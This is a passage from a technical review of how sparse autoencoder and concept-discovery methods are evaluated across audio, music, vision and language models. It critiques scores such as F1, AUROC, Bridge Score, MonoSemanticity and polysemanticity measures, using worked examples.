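Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, did compare SAEs with the original representation. A codec compresses sound into a short code and rebuilds it. They averaged each recording's representation over time, trained SAEs of 16 configurations on these averages, and trained a classifier to tell American from British accents. The score is the change in F1 relative to a classifier on the original average:

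$$\Delta F_1 = F_1^{\text{SAE}} - F_1^{\text{original}}.$$

A value near zero means that the SAE has kept the accent information. These are the results for the sparsest setting and the smallest dictionaries, with F1 in percent:

| Codec | Active latents | F1 on original | $\Delta F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec (6 kbps) | 7 | 80.2 | −17.3 |
| Mimi | 26 | 88.8 | −6.4 |
| DAC | 52 | 79.7 | −5.6 |
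| SpeechTokenizer | 52 | 92.4 | −4.5 |

DAC did best in 13 of the 16 configurations, and SpeechTokenizer did best in 14 of 16 on a second task, distinguishing American accents from accents outside both regions. Wang and colleagues interpret a smaller loss as greater interpretability. But they set the number of active latents in proportion to the size of each codec's representation, which gave EnCodec only seven, and the loss in the table falls as the number of active latents rises. The number of latents can't be the whole explanation, since a 1.5 kbps version of EnCodec lost only 7.3 points with the same seven. Still, a comparison with equal numbers of active latents would be more convincing.

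Subtraction also favours codecs that start with a lower F1. Mimi ranks below DAC, even though its F1 after the loss is still higher (about 82, compared with 74).

Wang and colleagues then gave the classifier either a list of which latents were active or the sorted strengths without the latents' identities. Mimi lost 8 points with the list and 39 with the strengths, while DAC lost 10 with the list and 5 with the strengths. Any matching score that treats latents as on or off would therefore miss much of the information in DAC's latents. Strengths alone predict accent surprisingly well, though. The recordings came from 11 datasets, so the strengths may partly reflect recording conditions that differ between the groups of speakers.

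### Chords and keys

Music has a structure that can replace most of the labels. Raising every note of a C major chord by one semitone gives C-sharp major, and twelve such steps lead back to C major. Lin and Xia (2026) used this cycle in *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* to find related latents in two music models, MuQ and MusicFM. They trained three SAEs on the same songs, with each SAE's copy a semitone higher than the last, and forced all three to use latents with the same numbers at the same moment. Latent 7 in one SAE should then represent the same thing as latent 7 in the next, but a semitone apart. They could then compare directions across SAEs to find each latent's "successor" within a single SAE and follow the chain of successors.

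Some chains closed into rings of twelve, including one for major chords and one for minor chords in each model. A researcher who recognises one chord in a ring can use the ring to name the other eleven. Given the times of the chord changes, MuQ's rings identified the root note for 85.3% of the music in a collection of pop songs, compared with 84.2% for a supervised probe. The probe did better when the task also required identifying the chord as major or minor (81.5% to 79.0%). Lin and Xia shifted the songs in steps of a twelfth of an octave, and they acknowledge that this may partly explain why the rings have twelve members.

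MuQ also had a ring related to key. It tracked the fourth note of the scale rather than the tonic, the "home" note. In a song in B-flat major, for example, one latent fired when the chord was built on E-flat. The SAEs had no clear latents for the tonic or the fifth note, although a supervised probe could detect both, less well than the fourth. Lin and Xia suggest that the probe detected them by combining other information. In support, they used hand-written rules to infer keys from the chord latents and got 64% right on one dataset, about the same as a specialised key detector.

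This is a clear case of a probe finding information that no single latent represents. MuQ may still use a concept of the tonic. If the chord latents already reconstruct the activations well, an SAE gains little from a separate latent for the tonic.

### How much evidence there is

Singh and colleagues believed in May 2025 that they were the first to apply SAEs to audio, and in February 2026 Aparin and colleagues still knew of no other SAE study in the field. More papers have since appeared, including *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026). *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses labels during training to separate what a person says from how they say it, so its method is not fully unsupervised.

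There is still much less evidence for audio than for text or images. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same eight tests on more than 200 text SAEs, and Klotz and colleagues compared four SAE designs on the same bird and object labels. But the audio studies mostly use different models, labels and scores, so their results rarely confirm or contradict one another.

| Study | Source of the labels or names |
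|---|---|
| Aparin and colleagues | Human event labels; automatic phoneme alignment; model-written captions for some latents |
| Faisal and colleagues | Model-written captions, checked by experts for 50 concepts |
| Singh and colleagues | Gemini and music classifiers, with some names by hand |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tags that people gave to recordings |
| Paek and colleagues | Calculations from the sound |
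| Wang and colleagues | Speakers' own reports of their accents |
| Lin and Xia | Chord and key annotations |

Faisal and colleagues' F1 of 0.60 and Aparin and colleagues' latents for "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping" depend on captions throughout. Captions are least reliable for speech. Aparin and colleagues' captioning model was trained mainly on music and sound effects, and it described a latent for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". None of these studies used AudioSet's strong labels for a more direct test, which would compare the frames on which a latent fires with the times at which people heard the sound.

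## Whether scores can be compared across vision, language and audio

A latent for positive film reviews will usually get a higher F1 than an equally accurate latent for a rooster's crow, because about half the reviews in a typical test set are positive and few recordings contain a rooster. A concept that is always on shows how large this effect can be. If a share $p$ of the inputs carry the label, the concept's precision is $p$ and its recall is 1, so

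$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

A latent that is always on gets an F1 of 0.67 on balanced sentiment labels and 0.04 on one of ESC-50's 50 classes. If a study tunes each latent's threshold to maximise F1, even a useless latent scores at least this much, since a low enough threshold makes any latent always on.

Label frequency also affects the F1 of useful latents. The table shows F1 on three labels for a latent that fires on 80% of the inputs with the label and, by mistake, on 5% of the others. It also shows the score after each of two corrections. The first subtracts the always-on score, and the second also divides the result by the largest possible gain, which is 1 minus the always-on score.

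| Label | Share of inputs | Always-on F1 | This latent's F1 | After subtracting | After dividing too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 50% | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| One AG News topic | 25% | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| One ESC-50 sound | 2% | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The latent is equally accurate in all three rows, but neither correction gives it equal scores. Subtraction reverses the original order by scoring the sound above the review. Klotz and colleagues' correction, which subtracts the score of an untrained SAE, has the same weakness.

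AUROC avoids the frequency problem because it depends only on the two rates, 80% and 5%, so it is 0.875 in every row. Resampling the test data until half the inputs carry the label also works, and gives an F1 of 0.86 in every row.

But the 5% itself depends on what the other inputs are. For a rooster, they are 49 other kinds of sound, such as rain and chainsaws, few of which resemble a rooster. For a positive review, they are negative reviews, which use much of the same vocabulary. Correcting for how often a concept occurs therefore doesn't make the two tasks equally hard.

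A rule that allows one latent per label penalises a broad label like sentiment more than ESC-50's narrow ones. Label frequency biases the comparison in the opposite direction by inflating sentiment's score, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

Researchers can also replace the maximum of 1 with the score of a supervised probe, since no latent can match a label that the activations don't contain. SAEBench's score for removing spurious correlations already has this form, with a floor and a ceiling measured on the same data. Using a probe's score as the maximum corrects for missing information and some labelling errors, but not for granularity or how a study pools its patches, tokens or frames.

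### How much pooling matters

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured how pooling affects concept detection in images and text, using the same network for both, a version of Llama 3.2. The task was to tell whether a concept was present anywhere in an image or text. For each concept and pooling rule, they chose the layer and threshold that worked best on validation data.

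The results below are for supervised concept directions, so they are evidence about pooling and not about discovery.

| Dataset | Labels | Random token | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | Everyday objects | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Pascal (images) | Objects and their parts | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | Materials | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
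| El Capitan (text) | Topics in software reviews | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| PERSUADE (text) | Parts of an argument in student essays | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| GoEmotions (text) | Emotions in Reddit comments | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

On COCO, the choice of pooling rule changes F1 by 0.47, which is more than the gap between COCO and the lowest-scoring text dataset when both use the maximum. If an image study takes the maximum and a text study takes the last token, the difference between their scores would therefore mostly reflect the pooling rules.

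A random token scores 0.47 on El Capitan and 0.19 on GoEmotions, and the reported averages give common labels more weight, so the last column doesn't show that Llama represents objects better than emotions. The order of the pooling rules is much better evidence, because each row compares them on the same dataset. The maximum scored highest in all six rows. For most concepts, detection worked best when only the strongest 5% to 10% of the activations on labelled patches or tokens passed the threshold.

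The GoEmotions result is less persuasive than the others because Goldberg and colleagues had GPT-4o surround the original comments with neutral sentences, which dilutes the average but leaves the maximum unchanged. They didn't do this to El Capitan or PERSUADE, where the maximum also did better.

They repeated the tests with k-means clusters and ready-made SAEs, matching each label to the cluster or latent with the highest F1 on validation data. With SAE latents, taking the maximum remained competitive, but the number of activations that passed the threshold made little difference. They suspect this is because SAE training already makes activations sparse. So a finding about pooling can hold for both images and text but not carry over from supervised directions to discovered concepts.

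### One method in three modalities

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, applied a single method to language, vision and audio models. Their "Bag of Dims" ignores learned directions and looks only at whether each number in an activation is positive or negative. For a given concept, the score of one dimension is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1 + |p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{out}}|}{2},$$

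where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of the concept's examples on which the dimension is positive and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the same share for everything else. A dimension that makes no distinction scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Like AUROC, the score does not depend directly on how common the label is.

Label-free discovery was run only on the four language models, where it grouped the vocabulary into 37,000 to 682,000 concepts. The vision and audio experiments started from labelled classes and identified the dimension that best separated each one.

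| Model | How it learned | Test labels | Classes with a dimension above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (vision) | Self-supervised, without labels | 12 broad groups of ImageNet classes | 9 of 12 |
| ViT-Base (vision) | Supervised, with ImageNet's labels | The same 12 groups | 11 of 12 |
| AST (audio) | Supervised, with AudioSet's labels | ESC-50's 50 classes | 50 of 50 |

Nalagatla and colleagues describe audio as the strongest of the three modalities. But the audio model, AST, was trained on AudioSet's sound labels, which cover many of the sounds in ESC-50. DINOv2 was trained without labels, so comparing it with AST changes both the modality and the supervision. ViT-Base is a fairer comparison because it was also trained on labels, but its test classes are much broader. "Dog" covers 118 pictures of many breeds, while an ESC-50 class is one kind of sound.

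The two vision models show the effect of supervision more clearly, because they share an architecture and the same 1,000 test pictures. DINOv2 reached an AUROC of 0.83 when using 50 dimensions to tell animals from everything else, and ViT-Base reached 0.98. The paper attributes the difference to the training objective alone, but the two models were also trained on different image datasets.

The counts in the table are less informative than they look, because each class is scored by the best of 768 dimensions and some classes have very few pictures. Only 11 of the test pictures show flowers. If every dimension were positive on a random half of the pictures, about nine of them would have the same sign on at least ten of the 11 flowers by luck, which is enough for a score above 0.70. DINOv2 has exactly nine such dimensions for "flower". For dogs, the best dimension would reach only about 0.58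 by luck. DINOv2's score of 0.67 for dogs is therefore much stronger evidence than its 0.74 for flowers, even though the 0.67 counts as a failure. The five classes with the lowest scores on DINOv2 are the five with the most pictures.

The classes are probably present in DINOv2 anyway, because one layer earlier, where the researchers compared each class with random sets of pictures, all 12 beat the 95th percentile of chance in both vision models. The audio result isn't luck either, since 47 of the 50 sounds scored above 0.80, while chance would reach about 0.63 with 40 clips per class. But the data can't support ranking the modalities based on "9 of 12" and "50 of 50".

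Their retrieval test has the frequency problem too. For each image or clip, they found the one with the most similar signs and checked whether it had the same label. The labels matched 93% of the time for DINOv2, 96% for ViT-Base and 97% for AST. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the vision test had two labels (animal or not) and the audio test had five, so guessing would be right 60% of the time in vision and 20% in audio. As a share of the possible improvement over guessing, the scores are 82%, 90% and 96%.

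### The same sentences, written and spoken

Researchers can give two models the same content instead of correcting for differences between datasets. Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues did this in *From Words to Waves* with SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They converted the sentences to audio with a speech synthesiser, then compared BERT on the text with HuBERT on the audio. They averaged HuBERT's frames over each word so that both models had one activation per word, and grouped each layer's activations into 600 clusters with k-means. They matched clusters to labels using the same 90% rule as Dalvi and colleagues.

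They also tested both kinds of model on grammatical and semantic tags. The score averaged the share of clusters that matched a tag and the share of tags that matched a cluster. BERT's clusters already matched tags in the first layers and scored highest in the middle layers, while HuBERT's matched few tags in the early layers and scored highest in the upper ones. The speech models scored lower overall. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that these models use less of their capacity for language because they also have to represent sounds and speakers.

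That may be right, but k-means would produce a similar result even if HuBERT represented both sound and meaning well. One HuBERT cluster contained names that start with a "j" sound, and another names that end in "-ton" or something similar. K-means puts each word in only one cluster, so a word grouped by sound can't also be grouped by meaning. An SAE would be a fairer test because it doesn't have this restriction.

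For sentiment, they used versions of the models that had been through extra training on the sentiment labels. Clusters of positive or negative words appeared only in the last layers of both. BERT had a fairly even mix of the two, while HuBERT's were mostly positive. The models' accuracy fits this pattern:

| Model | Accuracy on positive sentences | Accuracy on negative sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (text) | 95.0% | 93.2% |
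| HuBERT (speech) | 93.3% | 87.5% |

Ersoy and colleagues suggest that speech conveys negative feelings through intonation, which is harder to learn. This explanation is odd because the recordings were synthesised from text and may contain little of the intonation that a disappointed viewer would use. HuBERT may instead be worse at recognising the words that make a sentence negative. Label frequency and vocabulary can't explain the gap, because both models received the same sentences.

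### Thirty-one things seen and heard

Photographs and sounds can share a list of labels, even though their content can't be identical. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (Ogata and Nakashima, 2026) paired 31 ImageNet classes with the corresponding ESC-50 classes, using 40 images and 40 clips for each. Guessing is right 3.2% of the time in both modalities, and each class is as narrow and as common in one as in the other.

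Linear probes were trained on every layer of several models, using activations averaged over patches or frames. The main model was Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that takes in image patches and audio frames almost unprocessed. Most such models first pass images and sound through a separate encoder network. At Gemma's input, the probes were right for 8% of images and 5% of audio clips. Accuracy on images rose to 95.5% at layer 21. Accuracy on sounds peaked much earlier, at 87.7% in layer 6, and fell to 36.1% by the last layer.

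Here the raw numbers can be compared, but the result depends on the layer. The peaks differ by about eight points, while the final layer alone would suggest that Gemma barely recognises sounds. Probes on Qwen2-Audio, which has a separate audio encoder, were about 97% accurate at every layer, so the clips themselves don't explain Gemma's low final-layer score.

Ogata and Nakashima also checked at which layer Gemma stops depending on these activations. They added noise to one layer at a time and asked the model whether the thing in the picture or recording was alive. Noise ruined its answers about images up to around layer 23 and had no effect after that, and audio had a similar boundary. By the last layers, the model has apparently already moved the relevant information to other tokens. A benchmark that uses the same layer number for both modalities would therefore not treat them equally,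 so it is better to choose the layer separately for each.

Each of the 31 paired concepts has only ten test images and ten test clips, and some pairs share little more than a name. For example, a photograph can't show the sound of a knock on a door. The probes are also supervised, so they don't test discovery. Running an SAE on the same 31 pairs would compare discovery in vision and audio much more fairly than setting ADE20K's results beside ESC-50's.

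### Why many latents fire for only one modality

If one dictionary covered both images and text, researchers could compare a single latent's behaviour in each. Models like CLIP seem ideal for this, because they place images and captions in one space and put matching pairs close together. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on the joint spaces of CLIP and three similar models. For each latent $i$ they computed a modality score,

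$$m_i = \frac{\text{average strength on images}}{\text{average strength on images} + \text{average strength on text}},$$

which is 1 for a latent that fires only on images, 0 for one that fires only on text and 0.5 for one that does both equally.

Most scores were close to 0 or 1 in all four models. The strongest latents had scores even closer to 0 or 1, and single-modality latents accounted for nearly all of the total activation strength.

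Some of the latents that fire for only one modality may simply encode "this is an image" or "this is text", but many do not. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each latent's direction as a classifier to tell images from text. Some of the strongest latents did this very well, but many others, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than guessing, so their directions carry almost no information about modality.

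The SAE's sparsity step causes this. Images and captions occupy somewhat different regions of the space, so the same direction can give slightly higher values for one than for the other. Suppose a "dog" direction gives 0.50 on pictures of dogs and 0.40 on captions about dogs, and the sparsity step sets any value of 0.45 or less to zero. The latent then fires on every picture and no caption, so its modality score is 1 even though the original values differ by only a fifth.

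Varying the training data from five images per caption to five captions per image changed the number of latents for each modality accordingly, while the strongest latents stayed much the same. So the number of latents per modality reflects the training mix more than the model.

The usual way of scoring is to find the latent that best matches a concept such as "dog". Searching in pictures and again in captions will probably return different latents, so the two F1 scores would describe different concepts. A latent's name can also be misleading. The method from *Discover-then-Name* labels a latent with the word whose CLIP vector is closest to the latent's direction. *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* points out that, in music, a latent close to a word may not fire on recordings of what the word describes.

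### The Bridge Score

Two latents that each serve one modality can still belong together, such as one for pictures of surfboards and another for captions about surfing. Papadimitriou and colleagues look for such pairs with the Bridge Score. For latents $i$ and $j$ it is

$$B_{ij} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big]}_{\text{firing together}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot d_j)}_{\text{pointing the same way}}.$$

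The average is over matching image-caption pairs, $z$ is a latent's strength and $d$ is its direction. If the surfboard latent has strength 2 and the surfing latent has strength 1 on the same 10% of pairs, and they are never both active on the rest, the first factor is 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2. If their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the score is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

Both factors are needed because latents for "beach" and "surfing" may often fire together while pointing in different directions, and two latents with similar directions may never fire on the same pair. The highest scores often linked one visual latent to a group of related captions, so the correspondence is rarely one to one.

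However, the first factor favours common latents, much as F1 favours common labels. Two unrelated latents that each fire at strength 1 on a random half of the inputs fire together on a quarter of the pairs, so their first factor is 0.25. Two latents for yaks that fire at strength 1 on exactly the same 1% of pairs get only 0.01. The second factor may filter out the unrelated latents, but a large Bridge Score by itself doesn't mean that two latents correspond closely. Dividing the first factor by the product of the latents' average strengths, or using a correlation instead, would correct for this.

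### Training latents to serve both modalities

*Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) tries to prevent these "split dictionaries" instead of linking their halves afterwards. It first proves that whenever a split dictionary describes a set of matching pairs, some other dictionary describes them using latents that overlap between modalities, with at most one extra active latent per input. However, the new dictionary has one additional entry for every pair in the data, so the proof shows that a shared dictionary is possible but not that a useful one exists.

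The experiments are more persuasive. Kaushik and colleagues added a term to the SAE's loss that compares the code $z$ of an image with the code $w$ of its caption:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}.$$

Suppose the image and the caption each need one latent at strength 1. If they use different latents, the term adds up to 2. If they share one, it is $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41, so sharing makes the term smaller. The full version also switches off a random selection of latents during training, the same ones for the image and its caption.

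They trained these SAEs on CLIP and on a version of CLAP tuned for music. To test whether the codes were still aligned across modalities, they classified images and recordings by comparing their codes with those of written class names. This method cannot work if a dictionary is completely split between modalities, because the codes never overlap.

| Test | Ordinary TopK SAE | Group-sparse SAE with masking | Original CLIP or CLAP vectors |
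|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet (images, 1,000 classes) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| GTZAN (music, 10 genres) | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| NSynth (musical instruments) | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The new training helped in both modalities, but whether it helped music more depends on which tests are compared. The group-sparse codes kept 95% of the original accuracy on GTZAN, which has ten classes of music, and 54% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of images. On CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, they kept 92%, so most of music's apparent advantage disappears when the number of classes is the same.

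Kaushik and colleagues also propose a score for single latents, whereas the Bridge Score is for pairs. It is the average similarity between all the images and captions on which the latent fires, with more weight given to stronger activations. A latent that fires for only one modality scores 0. A separate model measures the similarity, and images and music need different models, so a 0.3 on images may not mean the same as a 0.3 on music. Kaushik and colleagues sensibly compare each score with that of the original CLIP or CLAP dimensions.

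Sharing also improved the latents' names. In one test, a probe was trained to detect blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, and the latents that contributed most to it were each named by their closest phrase. The ordinary SAE's list included "cactus" and "heron". The group-sparse SAE's list was mostly phrases such as "blonde woman", which showed that the probe associated blonde hair with women.

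*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) trains one dictionary of 8,192 latents on DINO's and CLIP's activations for an image and CLIP's activations for its caption. For each image and caption, it adds up each latent's values across the three sets of activations, picks the latents with the highest totals and makes all three sets use them. It also trains each set's code to reconstruct the other two sets.

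As a result, 84% of the latents were active for all three sets of activations and the rest for none. When latents were selected separately for each set, 49% were active for only two of the three, even with training to reconstruct each set from the others. An earlier method, the Universal SAE, had 45% active for all three. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also scored how far each latent's concept agreed across the three, where 1 means complete overlap, and report 0.80 for SPARC and 0.22 for the Universal SAE. Some of SPARC's agreement is built in, because a latent that responds strongly to the caption can be selected for the image too.

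### Good translation without consistent concepts

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Boutin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things researchers may mean by "aligned" dictionaries. Translation means that encoding an input with model A's encoder and decoding the result with model B's dictionary gives B's activation for that input. Concept consistency means that both encoders produce the same code for the same input.

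Translation can succeed without consistency. Suppose B's dictionary contains two nearly identical "dog" directions, latents 1 and 2, and that A's encoder always uses latent 1 for dogs while B's always uses latent 2. Translation from A to B still works, because either latent rebuilds B's activation for a dog, but no latent fires for dogs in both models. Dhimoila and colleagues prove that translation and consistency are equivalent if reconstruction is perfect and no two codes produce the same activation, but SAEs need not meet either condition.

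The InterVenchA benchmark scores the two separately. The scores below come from SAEs trained on three vision models (ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP), so they can be used to compare models but not modalities.

| What the SAEs learned to do | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct only | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| Reconstruct and translate | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Reconstruct and agree on codes | 0.055 | 0.602 |
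| All three | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| All three, with 1 in 1,000 inputs paired | 0.738 | 0.795 |

SAEs trained to translate were good at it, but their concepts were inconsistent. Training for consistency alone produced SAEs that could hardly translate, and it lowered the quality of their concepts from 0.91 to 0.58 on the benchmark's scale.

In the last row, training paired activations from the same input for only one input in 1,000. For the rest, it required only that the overall distributions match. Without those few pairs, the same training scored close to zero on both measures. Needing so few pairs is encouraging for modalities where matching examples are scarce, such as audio. When applied to DINOv2 and a separate text model, the method classified ImageNet images using only written class names and matched the accuracy of an earlier method built for such transfer.

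If translation between two vision models can succeed without consistent concepts, there is little reason to trust it as a test of shared concepts between images and text, where the activations differ more. Latents that have nothing in common may still translate well enough to produce a high score on matching images to captions.

Consistency scores can also mislead when a model combines its inputs. Dhimoila and colleagues tested crosscoders, which add the outputs of several models' encoders into one shared code. The shared code scored 0.794 for consistency, but the score fell to 0.000 when each encoder had to produce a code separately. SPARC also combines its inputs before selecting latents, so its score of 0.80 could partly have the same cause. Testing it on an image alone, then on the caption alone, would show how many of its latents respond to both.

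## Scores that need no labels

Many of the problems so far come from the labels, which are incomplete, sometimes wrong, and often broader or narrower than the concepts in a dictionary. Without labels, researchers can still measure how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, how similar a latent's examples are, whether a person or a language model can tell what those examples share, whether another training run finds the same latent, and whether the model's output depends on that latent. But these measures need a substitute for the labels, such as similarity scores from another network, and the substitute introduces its own errors.

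### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a dictionary rebuilds activations. The usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat x_n\rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \bar x\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and returning the average every time scores 0. Because allowing more active latents usually raises $R^2$, papers report it together with the average number of latents active per input.

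A high $R^2$ shows that the dictionary has kept most of the information in the activations. This is not one of the five senses of "meaningful", and it can conflict with them. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on CLIP with different limits on the number of active latents. $R^2$ rose from 31% with one active latent to 67% with 20 and 75% with 50, but the latents became less focused on a single kind of image. The researchers chose 20 as a compromise.

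$R^2$ also weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of how the model uses it. Suppose 99% of the variation in a language model's activations concerns topic and 1% concerns negation. A dictionary that drops only negation still has an $R^2$ of 0.99, although the model could no longer distinguish "good" from "not good" using the rebuilt activations. To catch this, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text, as SAEBench does. This test still scores the dictionary as a whole, so a rotated dictionary with unreadable concepts could pass.

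### Coherence as another network sees it

Pach and colleagues' MonoSemanticity score (MS) measures how alike the images are that activate a latent. A separate image network turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images $n$ and $m$. The latent's activations are rescaled to $\tilde a_n$, which is 0 for the weakest image and 1 for the strongest. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by activation:

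$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

Suppose a latent fires at full strength on two pictures of parrots and at half strength on a picture of a ruler. The parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler picture. The parrot pair has a weight of 1 and the other two pairs have a weight of 0.5 each, so the score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.5. Without the ruler picture, it would be 0.9.

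Pach and colleagues checked MS, which is a substitute for recognition by people, against human judgments. They showed annotators the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two neurons or latents and asked which set looked more similar and focused. Over 1,000 pairs, the majority of three annotators agreed with MS about 83% of the time. Agreement was 57% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

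The choice of image network matters a great deal, though. These are the average scores for the last layer of a large CLIP model, judged by two different networks:

| Network that judges similarity | CLIP's own neurons | Latents of a Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| A smaller CLIP | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The latents are the same in both rows. They score about 17 times as high as the neurons when DINOv2 measures similarity, but only 1.3 times as high when CLIP does. The smaller CLIP seems to give even unrelated photographs a similarity of nearly 0.5, so its lowest scores are much higher. The choice of network affects the ranking less than the size of the scores. In the user study, Pach and colleagues found that the two networks agreed with the annotators about equally often.

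The neurons' scores are also suspiciously uniform. With DINOv2 as the judge, they average 0.0135 at all five layers tested and barely vary between neurons. The rescaling probably explains this. A neuron is rarely inactive, so a typical image gets a weight of around a half, and the score is close to the average similarity of all pairs in the collection. The score therefore says little about whether the images that activate the neuron most strongly have anything in common. Setting all but the strongest activations to zero would give a fairer comparison with SAE latents.

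If a latent fires on only two images, its score is just the similarity of those two, so two near-duplicate photographs are enough for a score close to 1. This may be why the best latent scored 1.00 at every layer when the SAE had 64 times as many latents as CLIP has neurons. But at that size, the average latent in the last layer of the Matryoshka version scored 0.13, compared with 0.23 in a smaller SAE.

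The score can also be too low for a latent that represents an abstract concept, such as Rao and colleagues' "asleep" latent. If the judging network places a sleeping dog closer to a waking dog than to a sleeping cat, the latent will look incoherent even though people would easily recognise the concept.

### Two polysemanticity scores

A latent with two separate meanings can still have a high average similarity. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compares two scores designed to detect such latents. It tests five concept bottleneck models that discover their own concepts and use them to classify images. Both scores start with the 15 images that activate a concept most strongly, each with an attribution map that marks the parts of the image responsible for the activation.

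Concept Polysemantic Entropy (CPE), an existing score, works through language. A model that accepts images describes the marked region in short phrases, and phrases with the same meaning are merged. If $q_a$ is the share of phrases with meaning $a$ and there are $A$ meanings, then

$$\mathrm{CPE} = -\frac{1}{\log A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} q_a \log q_a.$$

The score is low when one meaning dominates and 1 when all are equally common. Wording can make it too high or too low. A latent for dogs' faces might produce "dog", "fur", "snout" and "brown ear", which look like four meanings. A latent that fires on both birds and building machinery might produce "crane" every time, even though it has two meanings.

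The new Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS) compares the marked regions directly, without using the descriptions. It uses DINOv2 to turn each region into a vector, then groups each concept's 15 vectors several times, into two to six clusters. For each grouping it computes the silhouette, which is high when the vectors are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. A concept counts as polysemantic if its highest silhouette reaches a chosen threshold, and VPS is the share of concepts that are polysemantic.

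The two scores gave conflicting results. All five models scored as highly polysemantic on CPE, with two Matryoshka SAEs, CFM and MSAE, among the worst. On VPS, those two scored best. Alshami and colleagues prefer VPS partly because earlier user studies found these models' concepts clear. However, some of that evidence comes from the models' developers, and two of the benchmark's authors also worked on CFM.

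Their own user study, in which 45 people rated 60 concepts, is better evidence. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.51 for VPS and 0.18 for CPE. They report both correlations as statistically significant, but their p-values don't fit a sample of 60 concepts. In a sample of that size, a correlation of 0.18 would have a p-value of about 0.18, so CPE may not correlate with human judgement at all.

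VPS has a serious blind spot as well. If a concept's 15 images have nothing in common, their vectors form no clear clusters, the silhouette is low, and the concept counts as monosemantic. It therefore has to be read alongside a measure of similarity. CBM-Bench has one, semantic coherence, which is the average cosine similarity between the marked regions in different images. On everyday scenes from COCO, the two gave these results:

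| Model | Concepts counted as polysemantic | Semantic coherence |
|---|---|---|
| CFM | 33% | 0.267 |
| D-CBM (clusters of image segments) | 38% | 0.194 |
| MSAE | 39% | 0.349 |
| DN-CBM (the SAE from *Discover-then-Name*) | 62% | 0.185 |
| SALF-CBM (concepts located with CLIP's help) | 65% | 0.160 |

D-CBM comes second on VPS, but its coherence is hardly better than DN-CBM's. Scattered images would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the images are scattered, because the coherence measure covers more images than the top 15.

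Both measures rely on DINOv2. When Alshami and colleagues repeated VPS with two other image networks, CFM and MSAE still had the lowest scores at low thresholds, but some rankings changed at higher ones.

### Intruder tests

Asking people directly avoids the second network. In an intruder test, participants see several examples of one concept and one example from elsewhere, and try to pick out the odd one. Chang and colleagues introduced a version in 2009 for topic models, which sort the words of a document collection into themes. They added an unlikely word to a topic's most likely ones. For instance, a test might add "piano" to "goal", "striker" and "referee". Models that predicted unseen text better sometimes had topics that made less sense to people. Similarly, a high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee readable latents.

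In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the test on four text classification methods, including their own, ECO-Concept. Participants picked the intruder from four texts, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Across seven datasets, participants were right 70% to 90% of the time for ECO-Concept and 43% to 85% for ConceptSHAP.

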